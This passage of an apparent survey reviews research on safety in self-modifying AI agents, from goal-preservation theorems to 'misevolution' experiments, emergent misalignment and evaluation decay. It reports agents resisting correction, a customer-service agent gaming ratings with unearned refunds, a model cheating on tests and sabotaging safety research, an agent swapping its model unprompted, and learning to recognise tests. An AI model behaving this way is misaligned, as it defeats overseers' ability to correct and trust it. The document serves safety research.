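The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, the ignorant agent might do so by accident, and the realistic agent does not. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will still choose the best actions by the original utility function in every situation that actually arises. Tiling agents are designed to preserve their goals in a similar way, through formal proof.

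The theorem assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, that modifications affect what the agent observes only through its later actions, and that nobody else changes the agent. It also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which real systems often don't know outside their tested range. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the game so that it reports wins, because this doesn't change the agent's utility function.

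An agent that preserves its goal also preserves any mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent with the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its goals gradually may modify itself so that it stops learning them.

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) proposes giving a system metagoals, which are goals about its own goals. One group is meant to keep the system's goals stable while leaving it reasonably free to modify itself. The other lets goals change but controls how fast. Goertzel favours a hybrid whose balance depends on the situation.

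Some of the metagoals in the second group use Schauder's theorem. Roughly, this says that if a continuous rule maps a suitable bounded set of states into itself, the rule leaves at least one of those states unchanged. For example, let w be the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to its users' privacy, and consider two rules for choosing the next version's weight:

- w′ = 0.3 + 0.5w
- w′ = 1 − w

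Starting from 0.8, the first rule gives 0.7, then 0.65, and approaches 0.6, the value it leaves unchanged. The second rule leaves 0.5 unchanged, but from 0.8 it alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. The theorem therefore guarantees that a stable goal exists, but not that the system will reach it or that its designers would want it. The theorem also requires that small differences between agents produce small differences between their successors, and crystalline parts of a program can violate this condition. Goertzel acknowledges that the theory is incomplete and suggests experimenting with metagoals in existing systems.

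### Safety after a model trains itself

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents became less safe as they improved themselves. They call such unintended and harmful changes misevolution. The table gives one example for each kind of component they studied. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen is a set of 160 requests for malicious code.

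| Component changed | Task score | Safety measure | Safety after a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | MATH-500: 64.8% → 74.4% | Safe answers on HarmBench: 64.0% → 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Part of SWE-bench: 46% → 60% | Refusals on RedCode-Gen: 99.4% → 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | HumanEval (programming): 81.6% → 93.3% | Refusals on RedCode-Gen: 36.3% → 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools from outside | Not measured | Malicious projects refused: 7.3% | 69.0% |

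In Absolute-Zero, a model changes its own weights by setting itself coding problems, solving them and training on the results. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training, and safety fell in all 14 comparisons, across four sets of harmful requests. The largest relative fall was in a coding model with seven billion weights, which refused 31.3% of requests for malicious code before training and 0.6% afterwards. Its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, so testing only its mathematics would not have revealed the fall in safety.

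The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues also trained the original coding model in the standard way on the correct solutions produced during self-training. The model then gave safe answers to 52.25% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 63.5% after the usual self-training and 70.5% before either kind of training. The researchers suspect that the pressure to do better at the task causes the decline. The experiment shows that harmless data can erode a safeguard, but the two training methods differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

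Another possible explanation is that safety training changes a model's behaviour only superficially, so almost any later training can overwrite it. In a separate run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually.

SEAgent is an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks suited to its current ability. After this training, the share of risky test tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Greater competence may explain part of the increase, since a more capable agent can finish more harmful tasks, and SEAgent's success on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. But it also intended to act unsafely more often in most categories, and it carried out some harmful requests that it had previously refused.

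Shao and colleagues trained one Absolute-Zero model on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen to teach safe behaviour. This recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points the model had lost on HarmBench.

### Safety as memories build up

An agent can lose a safeguard even if its weights never change. SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, summarized useful strategies from three rounds of software problems and added them to its prompt. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests then fell by 45 percentage points, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. After the change, a quarter of its answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

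Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level. The instruction didn't reduce the agent's score on 50 software problems.

In a second test, Shao and colleagues gave models invented records of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. The test had 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one case, the records gave emergency-room referrals low ratings, and the new request came from a user who had been shot in the chest. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to go to the emergency room immediately and explained that the low ratings probably came from less serious cases.

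Without the records, none of the models acted unsafely. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in 39 of the 40 cases in one run, and GPT-5 in 14. GPT-5 never acted unsafely in sales or finance. The effect of misleading records therefore depends heavily on the model. The researchers wrote these records, so the results show how models react to misleading experience but not how often agents acquire it.

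In a longer simulation, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and took the same ten safety tests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was one run, but it shows that safety can fall abruptly as well as gradually.

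### Unsafe tools and workflows

Agents that write their own tools can carry a flaw from a harmless task into a dangerous one. In one of 25 test cases, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive of files and could save a tool for unpacking archives. The next archive might contain a file whose name would place it in a protected system folder. A tool that doesn't check file names would unpack the first archive correctly but could overwrite a system file when reused on the next.

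Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of these second tasks involved an unsafe tool or an unsafe use of a safe one. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The test didn't include a comparison to agents that write a new tool each time, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from reuse.

Agents can also adopt tools from outside. Shao and colleagues made 371 test samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn the samples into tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the samples, and the worst refused only one sample. But the researchers had instructed the models to read mainly the project's description and to use the code only for reference, which probably made the malicious code harder to notice. When the instructions included a safety check, two of the models refused almost 70% of the samples.

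The workflow experiment started with a program that called a model once to write code. AFlow, a system that searches for better arrangements of model calls, modified this program over 20 rounds. The final version wrote three solutions and selected one. This raised its accuracy, but its refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Selecting among several attempts can remove a safeguard, even though it seems harmless. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time and the selector always prefers a solution to a refusal, the program refuses only when all three attempts do, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. This is close to the observed 5.6%, but real attempts at the same request are not independent, so other changes to the workflow may also have contributed. Telling the selector to avoid harmful solutions raised refusals only to 13.1%.

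### Other tests of self-evolving agents

Later studies mostly support the general finding. *SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with unmodified ones in 3,435 attempts each, using three base models and three kinds of modification. The self-evolving agents had 1,105 safety failures (32%) and the unmodified ones had 833 (24%). This difference is far too large to be due to chance if the attempts were independent. However, according to the paper, the sequences of changes it found may not represent all possible ones. The unmodified agents also failed often, so self-modification added to an existing problem.

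*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined cases in which experience stored in an agent's memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. It found that even harmless experience can do this, because it consists mostly of actions to take. For example, notes on lighting a stove are useful for cooking, but they could also lead a household robot to light one in a room full of gas.

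*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) used Shao and colleagues' safety measures in its own memory and tool experiments, so its tests come closest to directly repeating their work. *SEABench* studied the question with different tasks.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on harmful examples can change a model's behavior more widely than training on harmless ones. In "Emergent misalignment", Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter as well as the code itself.

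Researchers soon reproduced the effect in other settings. "Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" (2025) produced it by training on bad medical advice, in models with as few as half a billion weights, and with an extremely small adjustment to a single layer. OpenAI's "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (2025) found that an internal signal associated with morally bad characters in text became more active after the harmful training. The proposed explanation is that training strengthens a general character that would write insecure code, and that character then affects other answers. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

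This matters most for systems that train on their own successes, because some successes involve cheating. In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, a model learned to cheat on programming tests during training and then behaved badly in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other bad behavior, though it still cheated. A self-modifying coding agent could have the same problem if its rule for accepting changes counts only passed tests.

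Shao and colleagues distinguish misevolution from emergent misalignment because their agents did not train on deliberately harmful examples. The two effects also differ in behavior. A model that loses its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, while a model with emergent misalignment may suggest something harmful to people who ask ordinary questions. Tests that contain only harmful requests could miss emergent misalignment.

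### How long a safety evaluation lasts

If these changes are common, an evaluation of the original system becomes a less and less reliable guide to the current one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes this argument about models that update their weights while people use them. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it gradually refuses less, even if nobody attacks it.

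The post treats memory as a separate and easier problem because developers can delete a bad document but don't know how to reliably remove a bad pattern from weights. This is a fair point about repairs, but SE-Agent's refusals fell by 45 points with its weights unchanged, so changes to memory can also make evaluations outdated. Switching models can do the same, and TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that in September 2026 the AI security lab Irregular observed an agent replace the model it ran on without being told to.

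One proposal is to re-evaluate the system once it has changed by a set amount from the tested version. This change would have to be measured in behaviour rather than weights, because the noise experiments showed that a tiny change to a few weights can do more harm than a much larger random one.

Regular retesting is another option, but it suits gradual change better than sudden change. If an agent must refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, and its refusal rate starts at 99% and falls by half a point per week, the evaluation stays valid for eight weeks. The customer service agent would have passed tests scheduled on the basis of its first 50 rounds, then failed within ten more. Evaluators could instead test after every change to a component, but according to the post, a system that keeps learning may learn to recognize tests and behave better during them.

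The post also suggests monitoring the parts of a network that produce refusals, which could reveal damage before behaviour changes. However, according to the post, most current methods for studying a network's internal workings depend on the network staying fixed. The whole argument is a forecast rather than an experimental result, and the post described continual learning in leading models as still fairly distant when it appeared in January 2026.

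### Whether the system can still be corrected

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, by the researchers who proved the reachable-family theorem, argues that a system must remain correctable after a change as well as behave well. The paper calls this property teachability. A system is teachable if it can still absorb new information from people, such as corrections and revised rules, after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make.

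For example, suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and each edit to the agent halves the influence of corrections. After seven edits, a correction has less than 1% of its original effect. The agent may still behave well and get better at its tasks, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem until somebody tried to correct it. Unlike a realistic agent with a fixed goal, which resists correction, this agent can become hard to correct without wanting to avoid it.

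The paper proposes giving each new version the same small set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour improves on related cases that weren't in the set. An edit that lowers this improvement below a minimum would fail the test, even if it raised the task score. The test must be outside the agent's control.

The experimental support is weak so far. In a small simulation, the researchers gave the same corrections to a classifier that had stopped training early and to one that had trained for longer. Accuracy on related cases rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first classifier and 0.44 for the second. The gains had a reported spread of more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers describe the experiment as an illustration and not as evidence about advanced systems.

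Critics might prefer fixed restrictions on what an agent can do, which according to the paper are often the best protection against immediate harm. A harder objection is that an agent that is easy to correct may also be easy to corrupt. The customer service agent became unsafe because it readily changed its behaviour in response to a customer's rating. Teachability is therefore a safeguard only if the agent can tell legitimate corrections from other feedback. It also conflicts with goal stability, because a system that perfectly preserves its utility function can't accept a correction to it.

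### Safeguards that held, and tests that could protect them

Self-modification can weaken some safeguards while strengthening others. After training, SEAgent's rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors, and stayed at zero in social media tasks. But it rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on websites designed to steal information. A single safety score can therefore hide changes in opposite directions.

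Whether safeguards survive also depends on how an agent decides which changes to keep. AFlow, for example, chose workflows by their programming scores, so it would not reject one for no longer refusing malicious requests. The misevolution experiments mostly show what happens when the acceptance rule ignores safety, and they provide less evidence about systems that test safety after every change.

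Such tests could catch the largest regressions with few requests. Before SE-Agent built up its memory, it would have refused all of ten randomly chosen malicious requests about 94% of the time, compared with only 0.2% afterwards. The fall from 64.0% to 59.5% on HarmBench is much harder to detect. With independent samples, a test would need about 1,800 requests per version to have an 80% chance of finding it. If that decline were spread over many small updates, testers would probably find it only by comparing the latest version with the original.

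Checks can also stop an agent from storing bad lessons. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that complete a task unsafely and then save the method as a reusable skill. It reports that a safeguard called SafeEvolve blocked the spread of these skills, and that a variant of SafeEvolve kept the agents almost as useful as they were without a safeguard. The paper recommends protection at every stage from writing a skill to reusing it, because a method that was safe in one task may be dangerous in another.
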